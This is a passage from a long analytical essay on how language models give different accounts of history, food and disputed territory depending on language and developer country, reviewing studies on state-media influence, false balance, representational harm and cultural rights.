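DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so its model may also favour China because it was made there. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tried to separate the influence of a model's country of origin from that of the language used to question it. They tested a Korean model (Bllossom), a Chinese one (Qwen1.5), a Japanese one (Rakuten) and two American ones (Llama 3 and GPT-4) in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English.

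The first part of the study had 70 factual questions about "your country", such as its name or international dialling code. The answers usually matched the country associated with the question's language better than the country where the model was developed. When the questions were in English, human raters found that Qwen1.5, a Chinese model, gave the American answer to 56% of them and the Chinese answer to only 9%.

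This part of the study shows which country a model assumes the user has in mind, not whether its facts change with the language. Someone who asks for "your country's" dialling code in Korean probably wants +82, so a model that gives +82 in Korean and +81 in Japanese hasn't contradicted itself. "Your country" has no clear meaning when addressed to a computer program, and GPT-4 often replied that it was an AI and had no country.

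The second part dealt with four disputes. One was whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korean or Chinese history, and another was about the "comfort women", whom Japan forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War. The other two were about islands, where the choice of name is also a problem. Kim and Kim asked about each dispute in four ways: as an open question, a request to judge as a historian, a true-or-false statement and a choice between two countries. They had people classify the answers because a model might itself be biased.

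Here the developer's country seemed to matter more. Bllossom mostly favoured Korea in disputes involving Korea, whatever the language. Qwen1.5 leaned towards China, though less firmly, and the Japanese model did not clearly favour Japan.

The individual answers are less consistent than this summary suggests. On Goguryeo, Qwen1.5 sided with China whenever it picked a side in Chinese or even Korean, but mostly with Korea in Japanese and English. On the comfort women, Llama 3's answers varied with the form of the question rather than the language. In all four languages, it took Korea's side when answering as a historian and when choosing between the two sides, but Japan's side on the true-or-false statement.

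All of these models are now old, and four of the five were small even then. The study asked each model 64 questions about disputes and took one answer to each, so it is weak evidence that any current model leans towards a particular country. Its suggestion that the developer's country matters more than the question's language in disputes also looks doubtful for newer models. In the inventions study, Grok 4.3 from the United States and Qwen 3.6 Plus from China gave a single name most often, and the models that did so least also came from both countries. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a 2026 study of how models judge political figures, warns that the two influences are hard to separate, because a developer's location affects both its choice of training text and the languages it supports.

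### Newer models

The most thorough recent comparison is about politics, not history. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, asked eleven models in 16 languages to write about 14 topics, including immigration and climate change. On each topic and in each language, every model wrote passages for one side, passages against it and neutral passages. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two opposing sets.

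Language, model and topic together explained only 12% of the variation in the answers. The other 88% was variation among answers from the same model in the same language on the same topic, and it came mainly from the wording of the request. Language accounted for 62% of the explained variation, or about 7% of the total, and the choice of model for 12%, or between 1% and 2% of the total. Some of the 7% attributed to language may be due to translation, since every model received the same translated phrases.

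Amayuelas and colleagues also checked whether the differences between languages matched known differences in cultural values, and found that they matched no better than chance. This counts against the idea that models reflect the outlook of each language's speakers.

Some newer models are very consistent across languages when they have to answer yes or no. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, but a Mistral model did so on only 50.0%.

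*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) found a small effect for history too. Models scored how the power of the state and of society had changed in five countries. Switching the prompt language moved the scores for 2020 by about a third of a point on average, much less than the differences between models. The effect may be small because the models often reasoned in English even when the prompt was in another language. A score also leaves less room for variation than a paragraph does. Language may have the most influence when models have to choose whom to mention, as they did in the inventions study.

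### Where the different versions come from

Writers in different languages often describe the same event differently, and a model learns from all of them. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares articles about three events in Romanian history, including the Battle of Posada against Hungary in 1330, across five language editions of Wikipedia. Each edition has its own community of editors, who often rely on their own country's historians. When the researchers asked models to handle the conflicting accounts, the models tended to "fix" the conflict by choosing one side.

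Historians in different countries may honestly disagree, but governments also shape what people can publish. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper in Nature, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence in China from the news into models. They searched a large public collection of training text for long word sequences from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.6% of the Chinese documents matched, and the share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

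To test the effect of such text, the researchers trained a small open model, Llama 2, on more of it. When prompted in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 additional documents gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original did nearly 80% of the time. The researchers also compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human raters, who didn't know which was which, found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free.

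The training experiment is the strongest part of this argument, because the researchers changed the training text and observed the result. The comparison between countries can't rule out other explanations. For example, even without state control, people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control best explains the results taken together. Their evidence is about current leaders and institutions, so it doesn't directly show how models treat medieval kingdoms or pickled cabbage.

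State media could have more influence in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China.

A government can also act on the developer directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between bias a model picks up from its training text and restrictions the Chinese government requires companies to apply. Either could have produced DeepSeek's praise of the Northeast Project. The milder answer in Korean fits the training-text explanation somewhat better, since a company that had to defend the project would presumably do so in every language. But the restrictions may work less well in Korean, so this isn't conclusive.

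### When presenting both sides is a failure

In the inventions study, an answer that treated credit as disputed counted as the fullest acknowledgement of the rival claims. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) often mark a similar answer as a failure, because they chose events where they judged that mainstream scholarship supports one account and a government or movement promotes another.

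The HistoricalMisinfo dataset covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, and pairs a factual account of each with a "revisionist" one. For the Sino-Vietnamese War of 1979, the factual account describes a large Chinese ground offensive, and the revisionist account calls it a "self-defensive counterattack". The study gave five models eleven kinds of request about each event, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post and a set of debate arguments, but it didn't compare languages.

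Three other models acted as judges. They first voted on whether an answer was closer to the factual account. If it wasn't, each judge gave it a score:

1. The answer presents the revisionist account as true.
2. It mentions the event but leaves out or softens the worst facts, for instance by calling a famine that the state caused "agricultural difficulties".
3. It shows *false balance*, which means treating the two accounts as equally valid, or setting out both without concluding which is right.
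4. It admits the central facts, but with hedging or small errors.

When the requests were neutral, the share of non-factual answers ranged from 10.6% for Grok 3 mini to 31.6% for Mistral 7B. Few of these were outright propaganda, since the lowest score made up at most 4.2% of the scores for any model's failed answers, or little more than 1% of all Mistral's answers. Softening was the most common fault overall, though Grok's failures tended more towards false balance.

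The rule on false balance makes sense for Holocaust denial, where an even-handed answer would misrepresent the evidence. It works less well for the debate requests, which asked for one argument on each side. A model could fail for writing both arguments and declaring no winner, and debates were among the requests with the highest failure rates. Some of the other failures came from a lack of knowledge. When asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, one model invented a burst dam that had nothing to do with the official Soviet story. The intended event was the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of radioactive waste exploded.

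The researchers then asked for the revisionist version directly, with requests such as defending a country against "false accusations". The share of non-factual answers rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. The models usually wrote one-sided history when asked to, but this doesn't show that they would mislead someone who asked an honest question. As with the forged newspaper page about Gwangju, the danger is to whoever reads the result.

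All these percentages should be read with caution. The models were medium-sized and are no longer current. The automated judges also disagreed a lot. One failed 8.3% of GPT-4.1 mini's neutral answers, while another failed 28.2%. The judges' majority vote matched the human majority 86.2% of the time, but that check covered only 30 answers, and the five human judges were all graduate students in language technology.

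The researchers wrote the reference accounts themselves, without professional historians. One entry is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", but its factual account gives 1968 as the year the revolution began. China, Russia, Germany, Japan, Guinea, North Korea and the Philippines supply 84% of the entries, so the coverage is narrower than "45 countries and regions" suggests. Guinea had by far the highest failure rate of the seven, at 38.4%, compared with 11.4% for Germany. That could easily reflect how little English text there is about Guinea.

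### Error, scholarship or flattery

If a model gives conflicting answers about a settled fact in different languages, at least one of them is wrong. Mosolova and Seddah found such conflicts in ordinary trivia. Larger models were more accurate, but several still did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

The same fault is much more serious when the subject is mass murder, and whether a massacre happened doesn't depend on the language of the question. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) examined three early chatbots' answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. Google's Bard was almost twice as likely to be inaccurate in Russian as in Ukrainian or English. Google has since replaced Bard, so the figure is only of historical interest.

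When an account is contested, two different answers can both be fair. For example, an answer in Russian about the invention of radio might discuss Popov and then Marconi, while an answer in Italian discusses them in the reverse order. A useful check is whether an answer would mislead its new reader if it were translated. Both radio answers pass, but DeepSeek's claim that kimchi comes from China and not Korea would fail, assuming it was about the Korean dish, because it contradicts what DeepSeek says in Korean.

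Fairness also depends on how the difference arose. An answer that follows Russian-language text reflects Russian scholarship only if Russian scholars are free to disagree. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model built in Latvia, argues that on some topics they are not. Russian web text on those topics tends to give one state-endorsed view because the law suppresses the alternatives, so the developers filtered it. That is a sound reason to filter, but somebody must decide which topics and sources to filter, and this gives developers a good deal of power over which history a model learns.

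Flattery would mean that a model changes its conclusion to suit the person asking. Popov's gain in Russian looks a bit like this, but Paulescu's rate in Romanian and Qwen1.5's answers about Goguryeo in Korean don't. A model that learned different things from text in different languages would produce most of these results without adapting to anyone's wishes. Where the press is censored, a favourable answer may also reflect what the government wants people to hear rather than what they want to hear.

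Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by keeping the language fixed and changing what users say about their nationality. If a model told an English speaker who claimed to be from Beijing that kimchi came from China, and told one who claimed to be from Seoul that it came from Korea, that would be flattery. Neither Guey and colleagues nor Kim and Kim tried this.

Guey and colleagues recommend that developers test models for consistency across languages, and that models used for teaching and reference show when credit is disputed. The second recommendation matters more, because a model that named only Marconi in all twelve languages would pass a consistency test without showing the dispute. Users who already know the rival's name can help by including both claimants in the question. Only 3.1% of answers to such questions gave a single inventor, compared with 11.2% for open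 questions.

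## Who is hurt when a model misdescribes a country?

A Russian speaker who hears about Popov, or an English speaker who doesn't, may be no worse off. Anyone who says an answer did harm should be able to say who suffered and how. Readers might form false ideas about other people. Members of a culture might be demeaned or left out. Users in some countries might get a worse product than users elsewhere, and writers might gradually adopt another culture's way of writing.

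### Readers who get the wrong idea

Most people who ask a chatbot about Manipur have never been there, so they can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one. A reader who believes a wrong answer may plan a trip around the wrong festival date, or expect a Manipuri colleague to follow a custom she has never kept. The first mistake hurts the reader and the second hurts the colleague, but either harm occurs only if the answer changes what the reader thinks.

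Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether AI-written history can do this. They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 US student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Each participant read Wikipedia's version, GPT-4o's default version, or a GPT-4o version with a liberal or conservative slant. All the versions were factually accurate. After each account, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

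Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47, readers of the default AI version 3.57, readers of the liberal version 3.67, and readers of the conservative version 3.36. The gap between Wikipedia and the default version is small, at 0.14 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader of the default version would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, when 50% would mean no effect.

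Even this result is uncertain. When the researchers analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default version had no detectable effect on any group, and a further analysis gave moderate support for there being no effect. The evidence for the liberal version's effect is stronger because it appeared in all three groups. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) also found an effect on attitudes in an experiment where 2,004 people viewed mock search pages.

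Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history study, said in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects "are modest but could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. They could also fade or level off. The experiment can't show which, because it measured opinions only right after people read each text.

Neither experiment tested a false statement about a foreign people. Readers might be easier to sway on a country they know nothing about than on strikes, where most Americans already have a view. The history experiment shows that checking facts isn't enough to prevent influence, because every version would have passed a fact-check, but not that anyone in the groups described was worse off afterwards.

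### People who are demeaned or left out

An insult can hurt its target even if no bystander believes it. Corvi and colleagues base their account of representational harm, defined earlier, on speech act theory, the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that saying something is a way of doing something. "Can you pass the salt?" has three layers. The *locution* is the words and their order. The *illocution* is the act the speaker performs in saying them, here a request. The *perlocution* is what happens as a result, such as someone passing the salt, or passing the pepper by mistake.

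A language model has no intentions, so Corvi and colleagues identify the act by how a reader would interpret the words under the ordinary conventions of language. Suppose a chatbot writes that a real South Indian starts the day with filter coffee. The locution is that sentence. The illocution is a description that treats South Indians as alike and makes coffee a test of who belongs. Its immediate consequence is that the chatbot has stereotyped them. The perlocution might include a tea drinker in Chennai feeling like an outsider at home.

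The taxonomy divides each kind of harmful act into patterns, several of which could easily turn up in answers about a country.

| Kind of act | Patterns that could apply to a country's people | Example, adapted from the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Describing everyone by one trait; treating one person as typical; saying how members should behave | "Those Russian trolls are always at it" |
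| Demeaning | Calling a group immoral, diseased or unsuccessful; treating it as foreign; reducing it to one admirable quality | "They are so brave in the face of so much adversity" |
| Erasure | Merging two groups; denying that a group exists; playing down its suffering, including by denying historical events; blaming victims | "It wasn't that bad for them anyway" |

Corvi and colleagues argue that these acts become harms when they entrench an unfair social hierarchy. To do that, the output must bring the hierarchy to mind and also present the ranking as right, give a reason for it, encourage people to act on it, or change which groups are recognised within it. A chatbot that called Kurds a kind of Turk would do the last of these. A wrong date for Diwali may bring Hindus to mind but does none of the rest, so it isn't a representational harm on this account.

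Corvi and colleagues are most concerned with hierarchies that affect people throughout society, such as race, ethnicity and religion. Their list is open-ended but doesn't mention nationality, so someone who complains of a slight to a nationality would need to show that it ranks people in a comparable way.

This account doesn't require any reader to think or feel differently, but the one Chien and Danks (2024) give in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* does. They define the harm as a change in how someone thinks or feels about a group, possibly their own, that could leave a person worse off. They object that most definitions describe behaviour, such as discrimination or violence, which they consider only a symptom. For example, a lender's software might label an applicant a credit risk but still approve her loan. She has lost no money, but she may now think less of herself.

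Chien and Danks also asked ChatGPT to name famous soccer stars and considered how its all-male answer might affect girls who play. One might lose interest, another might train harder, and a third might not care. Whether the answer does harm depends on the reader, so counting outputs can't measure the harm. Psychologists already have questionnaires for stress, social anxiety and group cohesion, but using them here would be difficult because researchers would have to question people before and after a conversation. Some effects could also take decades to appear, and tracing them to one chat would be harder still.

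If a chatbot says something demeaning that nobody believes or minds, Corvi and colleagues can still count it as a harm, while Chien and Danks don't. Chien and Danks's answer seems more useful for deciding whether a particular person has been hurt, because evidence could prove it wrong. But they also treat changes that only "potentially" make someone worse off as harms, which makes it harder to tell an injury from a risk of one.

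They also argue that some representational harms are justified. More varied pictures of computer scientists might make men less likely to see themselves in the job, but men had no right to that advantage. By the same reasoning, a patriotic reader who is upset by an accurate account of their country's war crimes has no right to a more flattering one.

In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on gender in photo searches that distinguish hurting people's feelings from changing their minds. They began by asking 80 people which of 80 everyday objects they associated with men or women. Only 13 objects, including handbags and trucks, seemed stereotypical to more than half of them. Nobody picked keyboards, though earlier researchers had treated software that wrongly detected keyboards in pictures of men as an example of stereotyping.

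The researchers then showed people search results containing errors, chosen at random. Some errors fitted a stereotype, such as a photo of a woman wrongly returned for "oven", while others contradicted a stereotype or were unrelated to one. People, especially women, found the errors that fitted a stereotype more harmful, but these errors barely changed anyone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Men tended to find it more harmful when the software wrongly saw cosmetics in pictures of men than in pictures of women. Partly for that reason, Wang and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on felt harm to decide which errors to fix.

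These results support Chien and Danks on one point, since a test that measured only behaviour would have missed the distress. The results also suggest that a single error does little to change what other people think of a group. The experiments measured immediate reactions to gender stereotypes in the United States, so they apply to national stereotypes only by analogy.

### Users who get a worse service

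If a product works less well for some groups than for others, the people it serves badly lose out immediately. Corvi and colleagues say that such a system *enacts* a hierarchy, whereas a stereotype entrenches one. This kind of harm should be the easiest to prove because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion changing.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans, each of whom had lived in only one country. Each wrote four short pieces in English: three about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks off. While they typed, 65 of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o for the next few words, which they could accept by pressing a key. The others wrote unaided.

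The model's suggestions suited American writers better than Indian writers. The first food it suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, the first festival was always Christmas, and the first celebrity was never the one they wrote about.

With AI suggestions, the average time to write a piece fell from 278 to 180 seconds among Indians (35%) and from 232 to 161 among Americans (30%). The difference between the two reductions could be chance, so the timings don't support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that Americans benefited more. Indians did worse only in how much speed they gained per suggestion, and they accepted more of the suggestions they saw (25%, against 19% for Americans).

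The study also reports that Indians edited suggestions in more of their pieces, 63.5% compared with 59.4%. The statistical test behind this is unsound because it treated 100 overlapping resamples of the same data as independent observations. The percentages varied by four or five points from one resample to the next, which is as large as the gap.

The much higher error counts for AI-written stories in languages such as Telugu and Odia are better evidence of worse service. If a developer offers its product as working in Telugu, it is fairer to compare Telugu speakers with its English-speaking customers than with people who have no product at all. The developer could reply that a flawed Telugu story is better than none, which is surely true for many users, but that doesn't show they are served as well as English speakers.

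### Writers who drift toward a foreign norm

Agarwal and colleagues have stronger evidence about how the suggestions changed the writing. They used a model to turn each piece into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Indian and American pieces was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Pieces by people from the same country also became more alike.

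To find out which group's writing moved toward the other's, the researchers compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who didn't, and the reverse. The Indians' writing moved more (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, against 0.12). The researchers also trained a simple program to guess each writer's country. It was right 90.6% of the time for pieces written without suggestions and 83.5% for pieces written with them. For the emails, which give a writer little reason to mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. That is only slightly better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian", since 36 of the 65 writers with suggestions were Indian.

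One Indian who wrote about biryani unaided described making it in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who had suggestions, praised its "rich flavors and spices". People's choice of topics changed less than their descriptions did. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of the 24 unaided Indians and 5 of the 36 with suggestions, nearly the same share. Indian celebrities made up 54% of choices without suggestions and 44% with them, but the groups are too small to rule out chance.

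There are reasons to doubt the similarity scores. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) challenges this kind of measure, but text length may not matter much here because the pieces were of similar length in all four groups. A bigger problem is that the analysis compared every piece with dozens of others and treated each comparison as independent, so the results look more certain than they are. The program's failure with the emails doesn't depend on those comparisons and is harder to dismiss.

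It's less clear that the writers were harmed. They were free to reject the suggestions, they finished faster, and the Indian writers' vocabulary became more varied. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that AI help may improve each person's writing while making different people's writing more alike. If so, every writer could gain while readers, or the culture as a whole, lost some variety.

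One reply is that suggestions can change what writers think as well as what they type. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned that way, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. GPT-4o, by contrast, favoured Christmas by default.

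There may also be practical harm. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) points out that people rely on their culture's way of communicating to maintain relationships and avoid embarrassment. A request for leave that seems friendly in Chicago might seem presumptuous in Chennai. If a boss refused the leave for that reason, the writer would suffer a real loss, though Agarwal and colleagues didn't ask any bosses about this.

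### Counting errors and counting injuries

The main objection to calling these errors harmful is that most researchers have counted faulty outputs and assumed that they harm people. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 257 papers containing 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles. Most of the measures assessed the model or its outputs. Only a quarter assessed how people interact with the system, and none of the 104 measures meant to detect representational harm did so. Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one part of a system to a harm that users experienced.

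Like the OECD, the review separates hazards from harms, which it defines as bad experiences people have had. By that standard, the finding that 88% of stories misrepresented India is at most a count of hazards, because the only known readers were annotators paid to look for problems. The review covers papers published only up to August 2023, so it misses most of the experiments described above. The lack of a traced injury may also just mean that few people have tried to trace one.

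People who think cultural errors matter usually reply that chatbots have enormous audiences. Chien and Danks give the example of an output that makes each person very slightly less likely to apply for a job. No individual would notice, but the effect on who gets hired could be large. Small effects add up like this only if the errors lean the same way, which random mistakes about festival dates don't. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found a consistent tilt when Gemma 3, a Google model, rewrote people's posts about feminism. Most of the new versions were more favourable to feminism than the originals. LinkedIn already offers users a rewriting feature of this kind.

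Repetition could also make an error more damaging. Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe a statement they have seen or heard before, which they call the illusory truth effect. Chien and Danks expect chatbots to strengthen this effect because chatbots tend to give one answer without a source. The prediction is reasonable, but none of the experiments above exposed people to the same error repeatedly.

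The lack of other sources matters most for places that get little coverage. A reader who doubts an answer about the radio can look it up in minutes, but one who doubts an answer about a small Ugandan community may find nothing, and asking another model may not help when no model has much information about it. Chen and colleagues found direct evidence in English for very few of their non-English questions, so many errors would be hard for an English speaker to catch, though this doesn't show that the errors hurt anyone.

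### A trivial error and a serious one

Who is hurt depends a lot on the error, as two examples show. For each, it seems worth asking how badly the error could hurt someone, how many people it would reach, and whether a correction would undo the damage.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans about 24 imagined AI failures. In one, someone preparing a trivia night asks a chatbot for all the African countries that start with K. If the answer leaves out Kenya, the worst likely result is that the host is embarrassed and a Kenyan in the audience is annoyed. A chatbot that made this error every time might mislead many people, but most would notice or could check a map, and one objection from the audience would correct it. Even a million such answers would do little harm unless they were part of a wider pattern of leaving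 out African countries.

Suppose a chatbot tells a student that the "comfort women" were all volunteers. This is plausible because Llama 3's answers sometimes favored Japan's side of that dispute. Anyone who calls such an answer an error has to be sure of the facts. Ortu and colleagues warn that some of their own labels for true and revisionist accounts may be disputable, and that historians' consensus can shift. The number of comfort women is still debated, but the evidence that many were coerced is overwhelming.

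A chatbot answer that denies an atrocity could hurt survivors badly, because it implies that they lied about the worst thing that ever happened to them. Survivors and their families are identifiable people, and the answer could distress them even if nobody else believed it. But they would have to come across it or meet someone it had persuaded. Its reach is hard to judge because chats are private. Historians can read a textbook that denies an atrocity and object to it, but they don't see what a chatbot told one student.

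A correction would also undo less of the damage. The developer could fix the model for future students, but would probably never contact those who had already read the false answer. The remaining survivors are very old, and some may die before anyone corrects it.

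## Can a nation or a culture itself be wronged?

When a chatbot denies an atrocity, survivors can say that it has wronged them. Many complaints about AI and culture involve no identifiable victim. In newspaper reports of his objection to the word *paocai*, Seo Kyung-duk named no Korean whom it had hurt. He was defending Korean food, or Korea, and his complaint describes an injury only if a culture or a nation can be injured.

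Some researchers assume that a culture itself can be harmed. Somnath Banerjee's *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2025) defines cultural harm as "the damage caused to a culture" by misrepresenting, marginalising or erasing its language, identity, practices or beliefs. Taken literally, this definition assumes that a culture can be better or worse off, apart from how its members are doing. It also assumes that a culture has a true description, since otherwise nobody could tell a misrepresentation from an unwelcome fact. Banerjee doesn't defend these assumptions, and a looser definition in the same chapter drops the second. Under that definition, cultural harm includes normalising practices in ways that conflict with a group's norms, so an accurate answer could be harmful if the group disliked it.

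Banerjee's experiments don't depend on the definition. He asked several models hostile questions about 11 cultures, such as how Bengalis exploit the poor, and counted the harmful answers. Further training cut the rate for one Mistral model from about 72% to 3%, but this improvement doesn't show that Bengali culture was worse off before. Banerjee says such answers matter because they erode a community's sense of identity and heritage, and it is people who have a sense of identity.

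### Recognition

In his 1992 essay *The Politics of Recognition*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made the classic argument that a portrayal can injure a people. The argument concerns *misrecognition*, treatment or portrayal that denies people equal standing in social life, whether or not it is false.

Taylor argues that people come to know who they are through conversation with parents, friends and the society around them. This dependence on others caused little trouble in older societies, because rank largely settled a person's identity. Since the late eighteenth century, people have increasingly believed that everyone must discover their own original way of being human, and others can refuse to recognize the identity a person discovers. If a society keeps showing some of its members a contemptible picture of themselves, they may come to believe it and fail to take up opportunities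 even after the outward barriers are gone. Taylor therefore calls recognition "a vital human need" and not just a courtesy.

So far the victims are individuals. To extend the idea to peoples, Taylor turns to the German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, who thought that a people, like a person, should be true to itself. Germans, for example, should not try to become second-rate Frenchmen. Taylor isn't simply endorsing this idea, since he sees in it the beginnings of modern nationalism "in both benign and malignant forms".

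Taylor's own argument for collective goals is about Quebec. The province's laws stopped French-speaking and immigrant parents from sending their children to English-language schools, and required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French. Taylor says these laws are meant to ensure that French speakers will exist in later generations. He thinks that defending them as a service to people who already speak French, much as a government preserves parks for people who like them, misses this purpose. If the purpose is legitimate, a culture's survival matters for more than what it does for its present members.

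The argument about self-image doesn't fit Seo's complaint very well. A demeaning picture distorts people only "to the extent that the image is internalized", and a professor who objects to *paocai* and gets into the newspapers hasn't internalised it. The argument better fits a child from a small language community who learns about her own people mostly from a chatbot. The philosopher Nancy Fraser avoids the difficulty by defining the injury as damage to people's social standing instead of their psychology.

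Taylor also limits what a culture can demand. He thinks that if a culture has sustained a whole society for a long time, people may owe it the presumption that it has something important to offer, though he is unsure whether this is a right. But nobody can have a right to a favourable conclusion, because a conclusion required in advance isn't a real judgement. On this view, Koreans could fairly object if a developer hadn't collected Korean sources on food, but not merely because a chatbot with plenty of such sources rated Sichuan pickles more highly than Korean ones.

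### Peoples whose history others wrote

Formerly colonised peoples have a stronger version of this complaint. Taylor describes the view that Europeans, from 1492 onwards, projected an image of the people they conquered as inferior and uncivilised, and often had the power to impose it on them. He credits Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique, with much of this view's influence. In Taylor's summary, Fanon's *The Wretched of the Earth* (1961) treats the image as the colonisers' main weapon and recommends violence to get free of it. Many people who accepted Fanon's account of the image rejected his call for violence.

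Colonial history matters for language models because it shaped the text they learn from. If a model says something false about France, people can check it against an enormous French record. In many former colonies, foreign officials and missionaries wrote much of the surviving record, so a model can repeat it faithfully and still be unfair. The shortage of local text is also partly a result of conquest, which was itself a wrong, so a developer who says there was nothing else to train on has a weaker excuse than if the shortage were bad luck.

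This argument supports some national complaints more than others. Korea was a Japanese colony from 1910 to 1945, so the name "Takeshima" is tied to colonial rule in a way that *paocai* is not. But South Korea now has universities, newspapers and a great deal of its own text online, which Lumasaba speakers in Uganda lack. The argument is also about peoples rather than governments, and minorities in many former colonies could make it against the national majority.

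### Would a mistranslated dish break the law?

In Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), as quoted by the legal scholar Céline Romainville, states "recognize the right of everyone" to take part in cultural life. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, interprets those words in its *General comment No. 21* (2009). Its interpretations carry weight but don't bind states.

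The committee says that "everyone" can mean a single person, people acting together, or a community as such. It gives indigenous peoples a right to act collectively to control and protect their heritage. So some groups have legal rights. But those groups are made up of people, and the committee does not give the right to a culture or to states, which instead have duties.

A Korean who complained about *paocai* under Article 15 could easily show that kimchi is culture, since the committee lists both food and language. A complaint about the islets would be harder to make because, although their name is part of a language, their ownership is a question of sovereignty, which this right doesn't cover.

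She would then have to show some interference with cultural life, but a Chinese translation stops nobody in Korea from making kimchi, eating it or calling it kimchi. The reader in China may have the best claim. The committee holds that everyone has a right to know and understand their own culture and other people's through education and information, and this reader has learned a little less about Korea than he would have from a better translation.

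Someone must also have failed in a legal duty. The covenant binds states, although the committee thinks that businesses have responsibilities too, and that violations can occur through private bodies that a state regulates too little. The complaint would therefore have to be that a government unreasonably failed to regulate the translation of food words. The United States, where Google is based, signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it.

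Regulation would also have to respect freedom of expression. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors a separate treaty on civil and political rights, said in its General Comment No. 34 (2011) that a government restricting expression must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and a specific threat. The committee also considers it unnecessary to ban advertising in one language to protect another if a less restrictive measure would work. It cites a case in which English speakers challenged Quebec's law on shop signs, the kind of law that Taylor is prepared to allow.

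The comment on cultural rights comes closest to addressing misrepresentation where it accepts that states may try to prevent the media from taking a culture's symbols and expressions out of context solely for marketing or exploitation. An ordinary translation error does not fit that description because it is neither marketing nor exploitation.

One wrong name for a dish or an island therefore almost certainly breaches no cultural right, although the OECD monitor's entry on Google Translate invokes such rights. A pattern of errors might breach one if a state was responsible. For example, parents from a minority would have a serious case if an education ministry replaced textbooks with a chatbot that couldn't use their language, or that taught their children false things about their own customs. The committee says that schooling should respect minorities' cultures and include their history.

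### Does a culture have interests?

A sceptic can accept all of this law and still deny that a culture is ever the victim. A culture doesn't feel or want anything. If every Korean were content, it is hard to see how Korean culture could be suffering. "Harm to a culture" would then be shorthand for harm to its members, and it would be misleading whenever nobody could identify any members who were harmed.

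An editorial in The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, makes a legal version of this argument, holding that human rights law protects the freedoms of individuals and not groups. That is too sweeping, because indigenous peoples have collective rights. But those rights don't refute the sceptic, since the law may grant a right only for convenience. Companies can own property and sue, yet few people conclude that a company can suffer apart from its staff, owners and customers.

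A better reply is that people can have some goods only by sharing them. A language, for example, is of little use to its last speaker. Each person who gives up a language for English may benefit, but the language can still disappear. If chatbots that work badly in Lumasaba speed up that shift, the result could be a real loss even if every individual chose sensibly.

This is a good reason to care about cultures, but it doesn't quite show that anyone has wronged one. An old building can also vanish without leaving any particular person worse off, and people can regret its loss without thinking the building was wronged. Similarly, Taylor's Quebec example supports a community's right to try to keep its language alive, but it doesn't show that outsiders injure the language when they describe it badly.

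### Pride, offence and harm

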